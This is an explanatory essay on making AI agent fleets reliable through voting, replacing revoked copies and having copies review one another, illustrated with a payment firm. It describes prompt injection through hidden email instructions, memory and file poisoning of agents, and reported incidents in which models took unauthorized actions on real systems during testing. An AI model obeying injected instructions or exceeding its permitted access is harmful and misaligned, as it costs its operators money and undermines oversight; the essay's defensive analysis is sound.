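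The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. The main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the published plan, and Zinner omitted a check, due before data collection, that the study would have failed. Zinner also made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis. The rise in complete failures therefore justifies repeating the experiment but is not an established effect.

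If the result holds, its importance for the payment firm depends on how the agents reach a decision. When a single objection can stop a payment, the firm loses money only if every agent misses the problem, which a shared false source would make more common. When four wrong approvals out of eight can release a payment, the table suggests the shared source would have made almost no difference.

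## Running several copies and taking a vote

The simplest way to use copies as a safeguard is to give several of them the same input and act on the majority answer. The argument for this assumes that each copy is usually right, that the copies make their mistakes independently, and that the software counting the votes works. Under these assumptions, the chance of a wrong majority falls quickly as the group grows. Eleven copies that each approve 10% of bad invoices would approve about 0.03% of them by majority vote.

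Researchers call this method self-consistency when the voters are samples from one language model. In an example from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 samples raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. According to the textbook, voting can work even if each copy is right only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers vary enough that the right one still gets the most votes. The payment agents can't benefit from this, because they have only two possible answers.

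### When most copies are wrong about the same input

A copy that is right about most inputs may still be usually wrong about certain kinds. Suppose 95% of bad invoices are ordinary, and each copy has a 10% chance of approving one. The other 5% are skilful forgeries, and each copy has an 80% chance of approving one. The table shows how often a majority would approve them.

| Copies voting | Ordinary bad invoices | Skilful forgeries | All bad invoices |
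|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 89.6% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 94.2% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 98.8% | 5.0% |

Voting cuts the overall error by almost two-thirds, and most of the gain comes from the first five copies. But a single copy catches one forgery in five, while a vote of eleven catches about one in a hundred. A fraudster who discovers this will send only forgeries, and the firm would then be better off with one copy. The wrong votes also look convincing, because for 62% of forgeries at least nine of the eleven copies vote to approve.

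If the firm instead paid only when all eleven copies approved, it would pay 8.6% of the forgeries, because at least one copy would usually object. But if each copy wrongly refers 2% of good invoices, the group would refer about 20% of them.

A majority vote can even raise the error rate. Suppose instead that each copy approves 2% of ordinary bad invoices and 60% of forgeries, and that forgeries make up a fifth of all bad invoices. One copy errs on 13.6% of them, almost the same as before, but a vote of eleven errs on 15.1% and a very large group on nearly 20%. The firm can't use a single copy's error rate to tell which of the two cases it faces.

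Accuracy can also rise at first and then fall as the group grows. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern and attributed it to tasks that mix easy and hard questions. For example, if copies err 20% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 60% of the time on the rest, the majority's error rate falls from 28% with one copy to 16% with eleven, then rises towards 20% as more copies are added.

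*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often adding votes lowers accuracy on a benchmark of hard science problems. For small models, a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the problems. This held for two model families on 151 problems reserved for a confirmation test. Neither the level of agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about each word was a usable sign that voting would lower accuracy. Because the models were small and the problems unusually hard, the result is weak evidence of how often voting backfires in routine work.

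Agreement among copies can be less informative when the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, though a model may still be more accurate that way. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but this did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

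### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting by copies comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves has almost no chance of finishing.

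In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of a puzzle to a separate agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The agent received the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. Other copies answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

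The mathematics shows why such a small lead was enough. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is about 35% if the required lead is two votes and 99.9% if it is three. Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error at a given step about a thousand times less likely, so a much longer task would need only a slightly larger lead.

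This calculation assumes that every step is equally easy. An early trial was consistent with this assumption but too small to test it well. Two runs on 10,000 random steps never erred on the same one, but with an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would have made only about ten mistakes, too few to reveal a handful of unusually hard steps among a million. In the full puzzle, when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if the errors were independent.

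Meyerson and colleagues reduced these correlated errors by discarding any answer that was in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asking again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Copies that went wrong often repeated themselves, so length was a warning sign that didn't require knowing the right answer.

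One step still needed 18 votes. Several copies read a stack from the wrong end, thought disk 14 was on top when disk 2 was, and chose the same illegal move. However, they wrote the resulting position in two ways, so their votes were split between two wrong answers. If they had all written it the same way, the right answer would have taken longer to get ahead and could have lost.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt supplied a complete strategy and each step had exactly one right answer that a copy could reach in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate could ruin a long task, and they suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make errors less alike. The payment firm could split its work the same way, for example by asking copies only whether the account number on an invoice matches the supplier register.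 The other copies would outvote one that misread a digit, but all of them would accept a false number in the register.

### A promise of 3.4 failures per million

Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing, allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a system from the company Lyzr that aims to meet this standard by voting. It splits work into small actions and runs each one five times on cheap models, with up to eight more runs if the answers conflict. They report 3.4 failures per million actions, compared with a 5% failure rate for a single agent.

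According to an appendix, the failure rates come from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, so they are calculated rather than observed. For 13 voters the formula gives about one failure per million, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

The correlations that Patel and colleagues report contradict the assumption of independence. They give 0.42 for runs of one model, 0.18 after making the sampling more random, and 0.08 for models from different families. They also derive an upper bound on the failure rate when errors are correlated:

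P(vote fails) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(vote fails if independent) + ρp

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 failures per million. The true rate could be lower, since this is an upper bound. But 4,000 is more than a thousand times the advertised rate, so the theory doesn't justify promising 3.4 failures per million.

Patel and colleagues calculate that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their formula mistakenly gives one minus the tolerable correlation. Under their bound, 13 voters could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005, and 11 would miss the target even if their errors were independent.

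Patel and colleagues' case studies are more useful than their headline figure. One of five agents checking a supplier's invoice added up a column wrongly, and the other four outvoted it. In another case, the agents split three to two over the severity of a security problem, which prompted a person to review it. Both are the sort of per-run failure that voting handles well, but Patel and colleagues concede that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

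### Votes among different models

A firm could replace some of the copies with other models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have scored about 98%, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

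Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that voting does not help. As in the programming experiments, it protected a buyer who might otherwise have picked a weak model.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

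The share of questions that every model gets wrong still matters, because it limits how well any vote can score. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this share on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no rule for choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Statistical models fitted to the failures of pairs predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2% of problems. The measured share rests on just 17 problems, but the gap suggests that a buyer who looks only at pairs will underestimate how often all the models in a large group fail together.

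Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures. Chen asked many models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model was right when given the options, but every model failed the same ten questions without them. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will probably pick the right answer even if none could have produced it.

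Real votes usually fall well short of the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was ten percentage points less accurate on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier set, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) also found that a second model could correct some of a weaker model's majority answers, but found no advantage over using the more accurate model alone in its comparisons.

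The comparison changes when the models are about equally good. Repeated samples from Chen's best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 1.25 independent voters, and any number of different models to at most 2.4. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples of the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from one to five points depending on how Chen divided the data, and on mathematics it was smaller and not statistically significant.

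A larger comparison also found a benefit from diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, with the largest reduction on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. For every 100 questions on that exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers, and left 5.5 more questions undecided. This trade-off would suit the payment firm if it sends undecided invoices to a person.

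### When the vote itself fails

Every decision passes through the software that counts the votes, so a fault there can make the whole group fail. In the earlier example of three independent copies, the majority failed on about 0.03% of bad invoices. If the vote counter also fails one time in a thousand, the total rises to about 0.13%. Adding copies can't bring the total below 0.1%, just as it can't bring it below the floor βp set by a shared cause.

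Deciding whether two answers agree can be difficult. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches. Patel and colleagues' system groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same, and then has a language model choose the best answer in the largest group. The system might also group two account numbers that differ by one digit. A single model call would then choose between them, and the other copies could not outvote it.

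In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat the vote as a component that can fail. They tested agents that read European Chemicals Agency pages and list a substance's official hazard statements. Agents built on three different models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. The vote kept any hazard statement that at least two agents reported.

| Reader | Failed runs |
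|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it offers strong protection to anyone who might otherwise have chosen Qwen. But GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well as the vote. The vote failed only once, after a technical fault removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining agents then had to agree on every statement, and one of them had omitted a statement.

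Luck also helped the vote. Qwen failed on the same three substances in all ten runs, while Gemini failed on only one other. If that substance had been among Qwen's three, the vote would have failed about seven more times. Three copies of Qwen would presumably have failed on those three every time, so a vote among them would not have helped.

Tunctürk and colleagues then estimated how the system would perform under other conditions. They added a common-cause term, γ, a beta factor applied to the best agent's failure probability. With γ = 0 and a voter failure probability of 0.1%, they estimated the system's failure probability at 3.6–6.2%. Raising γ to 1 increased the upper end to 7.2% but barely changed the lower end. Raising the voter's failure probability to 5% moved the range to 8.3–10.8%, which removed most of the vote's advantage over Gemini alone, whose range was 8.2–12.6%.

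Shared causes may still be important. In this model, the shared part can't be larger than the failure probability of the best agent, and GPT-5-mini never failed in the tests. The term also leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker agents, even though those two failing together would lose the vote.

Nine substances, not chosen at random, are too few to settle whether the vote is better or worse than the best model. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once instead of treating its ten runs as separate evidence, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped widely.

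### Votes after a discussion

Many systems let agents discuss a question before they vote. But a vote, like a panel of AI judges, depends on informative disagreement among its members. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested how much of that disagreement remains after agents talk to each other. They gave 25 copies of one small model different roles and opinions on a contested question, such as whether to increase immigration. The agents then exchanged arguments for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same agents read only their own earlier replies.

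The groups ended with less varied opinions than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. Isolated agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average, so part of the convergence came from the model itself. Groups lost between 70% and 86%, depending on which agents could read each other. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, often with a more extreme view than it started with.

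By the second round, the groups had already lost more than 60% of the variance they would lose by the tenth. Fadel and colleagues tried three sets of instructions for preserving differences, including one that asked each agent to reason from its own role. The instructions mostly delayed convergence by about a round.

The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion makes a group less accurate. The models were also far smaller than those that firms use for important work. But unanimity after a discussion is weaker evidence than unanimity before it. The payment firm should therefore record each copy's decision before any copy reads another's. If it also records the decisions after a discussion, it can check whether the discussion corrected more mistakes than it spread, using invoices whose true status it later learns.

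## Replacing a revoked agent with a fresh copy

The firm holds a vote before sending a payment. If a forged invoice still gets through, the firm will probably revoke the copy that approved it and start a new one from the same template. The swap takes seconds and stops an agent that might do more damage. Whether it also makes the next forgery less likely to succeed depends on where the fault was.

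### What the new copy inherits

Revoking an agent is harder when other systems have already agreed to trust it. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines SAGA, a system in which owners revoke their agents through a central registry. Agents contact each other with access tokens that expire after a certain time or number of requests, and they must go back to the registry before getting new ones. A revoked agent can presumably use its existing tokens until they expire, so revocation takes effect sooner if tokens are short-lived. The agents also all depend on the registry, and an attacker who controls part of it can silently discard an owner's revocation request, so that the agent keeps its access.

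If revocation works, the old copy's credentials and conversation are gone. The new copy inherits everything in the template. The firm might wipe the stored memory, or pass it on so that the new copy has a record of which invoices are still open.

| Where the fault lies | What the new copy gets | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in one run | The same chance of failing on that input | The new copy may get the same invoice right |
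| The old copy's conversation | An empty conversation | Removes the fault until similar text arrives |
| Stored memory | The old memory, unless the firm cleans it | Removes the fault only if the firm cleans the memory |
| System prompt, tools or settings | The same ones | None |
| Weights | The same ones | None |
| Outside data, such as the supplier register | The same data | None |

Many failures have more than one source. If a copy obeys instructions hidden in an email, the instructions are in its conversation, but the tendency to obey them comes from the weights. Replacing the copy removes the email, but the new copy is just as likely to obey another one. Replacement also doesn't undo what the old copy did. Any money it sent is already gone, and other agents may already have acted on its messages.

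### The same invoice a second time

Suppose the firm gives the replacement the invoice that fooled its predecessor. As with two separately written programs, the first failure suggests that the input is hard, which raises the chance of a second failure from p to p + Var(θ)/p. That can also be written as

P(replacement fails, given that the first copy failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ]

Suppose an agent that approves 1% of bad invoices is revoked after approving one, and a fresh copy reviews the same invoice. The copy has a 10% chance of approving it if the agent's errors are spread over a tenth of bad invoices, each of which a copy approves 10% of the time. The chance is 100% if the errors all fall on the 1% of bad invoices that every copy approves.

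In the first case, the new copy catches nine out of ten of the invoices that fooled the old one, but a forger can still get an invoice approved by resubmitting it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a forger who submits the same invoice 22 times has a 90% chance that at least one copy will approve it.

On ordinary tasks, language models are often nearer to the second case. In the repeated runs on GAIA's easiest questions, GPT-5 failed 86% of the time on a question it had already failed once. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one business task, where the figure was about 16%, so a fresh copy would usually have done no harm.

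The formula no longer applies if something in the old conversation helped cause the failure, because a copy with an empty conversation receives a different and perhaps easier input.

### Learning about the template from one failure

The replacement will mostly handle other invoices, and for those the first failure matters as evidence. Suppose the firm runs a single copy and thinks there is a 10% chance that its template has a serious fault. With the fault, a copy fails in half of all months. Without it, a copy fails in 1% of months. Before anything goes wrong, the chance of a failure in a given month is

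0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

or about 6%. Then the copy fails in its first month. Of that 0.059, the faulty template accounts for 0.05, so the probability that the template has the fault is now 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. The replacement's risk in its first month is therefore

0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.01

which is about 42.5%. A firm that still expects 6% is wrong by a factor of seven. The template is no worse than it was the month before, but the firm now has a good reason to distrust it.

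A lower starting estimate would reduce the replacement's risk, but by less than one might hope. If the firm had put the chance of a serious template fault at 1%, one failure would raise that estimate to 34%, and the replacement's monthly risk would be about 17%. With the original estimate of 10%, the replacement would have to run for six months without a failure before the probability of such a fault fell back below 10%.

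A large fleet can provide much better evidence. Suppose ten copies worked through the same month and only one failed. If the template had the fault, about five should have failed, so the probability of a template fault falls to about 1.2%, and replacing the failed copy looks reasonable. But this holds only if all ten copies received the same kinds of invoice. If one copy received the forgery and the other nine saw nothing similar, the nine clean records are no evidence that those copies would have caught it.

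The firm can test where the fault lies if it keeps the failed copy's conversation and memory. It could show the forged invoice to 20 fresh copies that can't make payments. If most of them approve it, the fault is in the template or the outside data. If none do, a fresh copy's chance of failure is probably below 14%. Next, the firm can rerun the test with the old conversation restored, and then with the old memory. Each step shifts suspicion to another row of the table. A nuclear plant can't start its spare pump 20 times under the exact conditions that stopped the first, but this test would take minutes and cost very little.

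### How often restarting the same software works

Computer engineers have disagreed for 40 years about how often a restart gets past a software fault. Tandem Computers, where Jim Gray worked, built machines for banks and other customers that needed them to run without interruption. Important programs on these machines ran as process pairs, with a primary doing the work on one processor and a backup with the same code ready to take over on another.

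Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software cause a failure only in rare circumstances, such as two events happening in an unlucky order. When the program restarts, the circumstances have changed and it works. Gray called these faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when someone looks for them, and the repeatable kind Bohrbugs. Gray examined the error logs of several dozen systems and found 132 faults in the program that manages print queues, only one of which also stopped the program's backup.

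A larger study, *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995), found a lower success rate. It reviewed 200 reports of halted processors from four months of 1991. In 138 of the 169 software failures that could be classified, or 82%, only one processor halted and the system kept running.

By contrast, bug reports from the late 1990s suggest that a restart would rarely have helped with serious faults in three open-source programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. Of 139 such faults, 113 depended only on what the user had asked the program to do, so they would recur on every attempt. One release of Apache, for instance, crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address. Another 14 faults needed a condition that a restart would probably not clear, such as a full disk. A restart would probably have got past the remaining 12,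 or 9%.

Much of the gap between 82% and 9% comes from what the researchers counted. The Tandem figures are shares of failures, so a fault that strikes often is counted many times, while the open-source figure is a share of faults, each counted once. Users may also not report crashes they can't reproduce, which would keep Heisenbugs out of the bug lists.

The two figures also define success differently. In 28 of the 138 Tandem cases, the backup survived because it never had to repeat the task. For example, an operator's command might have crashed the primary, and nobody sent that command to the backup. In another 22 cases, the fault had stopped a processor that was running a backup, so there was nothing to take over. Without these 50 cases, the success rate falls to 74%. Lee and Iyer could confirm only 40 cases in which the backup repeated the failed task and completed it. In 17 other cases,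 the same fault stopped the backup too. That suggests a success rate of about 70% when the backup repeats the task, but the reason for nearly a third of the single halts remained unknown.

Tandem probably also tested its software more heavily than the open-source developers did, and testing tends to remove repeatable faults first. The same should be true of AI agents, so a restart should help more if a firm has tested its template thoroughly on realistic invoices, at least until a fraudster finds something the tests missed.

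When a Tandem backup succeeded, it was usually because its situation differed from the primary's. In one case described by Lee and Iyer, a busy processor had run out of buffer space, and a faulty routine reported that it had found some. The backup ran the same faulty routine, but its own processor probably had free space. Gray pointed out that this advantage disappears if the two processors execute the same instructions in lockstep, since both will then fail in the same way.

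A replacement payment agent differs from its predecessor in its random sampling and its empty conversation. These differences should help if the old copy had become confused after processing many invoices. They will probably do little about a skilful forgery, because the trigger is in the request itself, as it was with Apache's long web address.

Successful restarts can also leave a fault in place longer. Of the 153 Tandem reports with a known software cause, 110 came from faults that someone had reported before. Some customers were waiting for a fix, but others had put off installing one because they had not yet had trouble and feared the change would cause new problems. Ten years earlier, Gray had likewise found that most sites relied on the backups until the next major release.

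### A backup that failed first

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the second if the first failed.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, although it had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after ignition the value became too large. The active unit reported an error and shut down. The main computer couldn't switch to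 the standby because it had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.

The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the inquiry board's report, the rocket left its path at about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

The standby was designed to help if a part broke in the active unit, but the fault was in the software, and the flight itself triggered it. Starting a third unit in mid-air would not have helped, because the rocket was still accelerating along the same path.

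The inquiry board therefore focused on the shared design. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* begins with switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off. The board also called for complete tests with realistic flight data before any mission, and for sensors to keep sending their best available data instead of stopping. The last recommendation has a parallel at the payment firm, where an agent should refer any invoice it can't handle to a person. If the agent crashes instead, the next copy will pick up the same invoice and crash too.

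### When the failed agent has changed its own records

Ariane's reference units could not rewrite their own software, but many AI agents can alter the files that guide their later behaviour, and need to do so to work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) divides these files into memory, instructions and configuration. An attacker who takes control of an agent through a poisoned document can use the agent's normal permissions to corrupt all three. A new copy that loads those files starts with the same corruption.

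Such damage can lie dormant. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 publications and reports on attacks against AI agents. Of the 34 attacks that poisoned an agent's memory or reference documents, 31 took effect when the agent later retrieved the poisoned material. A replacement that uses the same memory will eventually retrieve it too.

Restoring a backup can repair a failed agent's files if the agent could not reach the backup. Chen and colleagues corrupted an agent's files and then tried to restore them from either a protected store or a folder the agent could write to. Both worked after ordinary corruption, but only the protected store survived when the attack also destroyed any backups within reach. The protected store also restored the files after each of eight other kinds of attack.

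In these tests the researchers already knew which backup was clean. A firm has to work that out, and the available detectors are of limited help. One flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 normal sessions. Another flagged only three normal sessions, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. Restoring too recent a backup brings back the corruption, while going back too far loses legitimate work. For example, a new copy that has no record of yesterday's payments might pay some suppliers twice.

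This dilemma predates AI agents. To hide a crash from its users, a program must keep saving its work, but to recover from the crash it must avoid saving the damage. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) found that these requirements conflicted for more than 90% of application faults, so the program could not recover without the user noticing.

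In Gray's design, the backup started with no memory of what the primary had been doing and relied on transactions, groups of changes that a database either completes or cancels as a whole. When the backup took over, the database cancelled the primary's unfinished transactions, and the backup began those tasks again from the original requests. A payment firm could copy this design by keeping the list of open invoices in an ordinary database, outside the agent's memory, so that a new copy could start empty without losing track of the work. This method cannot reverse a payment that has already reached a fraudster's account.

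Researchers have paid little attention to revoking and replacing AI agents. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in the publications they reviewed, and 86% were for prevention or detection. Only 14 were corrective measures, which include cleaning memory and replacing an agent, and only two were recovery measures, which include revocation. These figures cover only published work, and firms may well have unpublished recovery procedures. But the lack of published tests leaves a firm with little evidence for judging whether a replacement has worked.

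Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey of agents that learn from experience. They warn that most tests measure whether a defence blocked an attack at the time, and so can't show whether the underlying cause was repaired. They found little evidence on how to repair everything that an agent has derived from one bad update. For example, an agent might summarise a poisoned note and later base a procedure on that summary. Deleting only the note would leave the faulty summary and procedure in place.

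A replacement with new weights may still have the old model's flaw if it was trained on the old model's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model came to prefer owls as well. The effect largely disappeared when the two were built on different base models. A developer who replaces a flawed model with a successor trained on its output should therefore start from another base model, or at least test the successor for the original flaw.

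### Acting on every copy

A fault in the shared weights or prompt has to be fixed in every copy. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. A false reading from one sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and every aircraft of the type had the same software. The US regulator ordered airlines to give their pilots new instructions but let the fleet keep flying. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after another false reading, and regulators around the world grounded the type. The two crashes killed 346 people. US airlines could not fly the aircraft again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

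By the time of the first decision, investigators had good reason to suspect software that every aircraft shared, and that should have counted for more than the small number of crashes. The decision was harder to get right at the time than it is to criticise now, because most crashes are not caused by design flaws and airlines could not operate if regulators grounded a type after every accident.

AI developers have begun to act on more than the individual run. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and the incidents involved three different models.

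Since three models failed in one environment, part of the cause lay outside any single template. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one of the three, Mythos 5, also took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found a pattern of "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Ending the bad runs and starting new ones would have fixed neither this fault in the model nor the environment.

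Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests as well. In October the company disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension covered every model under test rather than a single template, and Anthropic could impose it without knowing exactly what was wrong with any of them. But the company can no longer use those evaluations to observe how its models behave on the live internet.

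### When to swap and when to stop the fleet

The case for replacing an agent with a fresh copy is strong when only that agent is faulty. Tandem's backups usually took over in about ten seconds, while Gray estimated that a typical outage on a conventional system lasted 90 minutes. A fresh copy also starts without the old agent's muddled or hijacked conversation, which may have been the only problem. The firm's other copies keep paying suppliers during the swap.

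The firm can't stop every copy each time one fails. If each of its 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given month even when the template is sound, the firm should expect about 100 failures a month. Stopping all the copies suddenly can also do harm, just as robotaxis that all halt at once can block a city's streets. A quick repair isn't always an improvement either. In Gray's data, about a third of system failures came from new products that still had their early faults, and maintenance caused about a third of the rest.

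The firm should revoke the failed copy in any case. What it does about the others should depend on three quantities: the probability q that the fault is in the template, the loss L that the other copies would then cause before the firm finds the fault, and the cost S of stopping them for that time. Stopping the fleet is better than only swapping the failed copy if

qL > S

The firm can usually choose an intermediate option, such as sending every invoice with new bank details to a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigation takes two days and a template fault would cost the firm $2 million in that time. Stopping the fleet costs $200,000, while the intermediate option costs $10,000 and prevents 90% of the loss. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

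| Probability of a template fault | Swap only | Swap and restrict the fleet | Stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $10,200 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 85% | $1,700,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 99% | $1,980,000 | $208,000 | $200,000 |

With these numbers, the restriction is cheapest whenever q is between about 0.6% and 95%, so the firm doesn't need a precise estimate of q. It should restrict the fleet as soon as it has any real reason to suspect the template, replay the forged invoice on fresh copies, and then lift the restriction or repair the template depending on the result.

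When the possible loss is much larger, the firm should stop the fleet at a lower q. If a template fault could cost $2 billion, and the restriction would still prevent only 90% of that, the threshold would be about one in a thousand. Few investigations could rule out a template fault with that much confidence in two days. An operator whose agents could do this much damage would need to arrange beforehand for people or other systems to take over the work, because otherwise stopping may cost so much that nobody dares to order it.

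## Using copies to monitor one another

Restricting a fleet limits the damage after the firm discovers a bad payment. To stop the payment before it goes out, the firm could have one copy of its agent check another. The worker processes invoices as before, and a reviewer running on the same weights receives each approval with its invoice. The reviewer's system prompt instructs it to look for fraud and block anything suspicious. This different prompt technically makes the reviewer a separate template, but the two agents still share weights and usually tools and data sources.

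### The miss rate that matters

Suppose the worker approves 5% of bad invoices. The firm tests the reviewer on known bad invoices, and it also misses 5%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.25% of bad invoices, or 25 in 10,000, will get past both agents.

But the worker has already stopped most bad invoices by the time the reviewer looks, and those that remain are the ones that fooled the worker. The firm therefore needs the conditional miss rate, which is the probability that the reviewer misses a mistake given that the worker has made it:

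P(harm gets through) = P(worker fails) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the worker failed)

If the conditional miss rate is 60%, 3% of bad invoices get through, or 300 in 10,000. That is twelve times as many as the firm expected, even though both of its test results were correct.

A gap this large doesn't require any leniency. Suppose one bad invoice in twelve is difficult, each agent has a 60% chance of missing a difficult one, and neither misses any of the others. Each agent's average miss rate is 5%. But every bad invoice that the worker approves is a difficult one, so the reviewer misses 60% of them. Dividing Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failure by the worker's failure probability, p, gives the general rule:

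conditional miss rate = m + Cov(θW, θR) / p

where m is the reviewer's average miss rate. A prompt about fraud helps if it lowers m, or if it changes which invoices the reviewer finds hard.

Gorbett and colleagues express the same idea with a measure called coverage, the share of the more accurate model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing. If the first model errs 5% of the time and the second 10%, coverage is 90% when their errors are independent and zero when the second model repeats every error of the first. The accuracy of each model is therefore a poor guide to how well one will check the other.

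To measure the conditional miss rate, the firm has to collect the worker's own failures. If the worker approves 5% of bad invoices, the firm needs about 2,000 bad invoices to obtain 100 failures. If the reviewer then misses 60 of the 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Engineers can plant mistakes in a test set much more easily, but the worker might never make those mistakes.

### Why a copy might make a good reviewer

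A copy is as capable as the worker, so it should be able to follow any reasoning the worker produces. It is also easy to set up, because the firm has already tested the model, connected it to the payment system and agreed terms with the provider. The firm also doesn't have to show its invoices to a second company.

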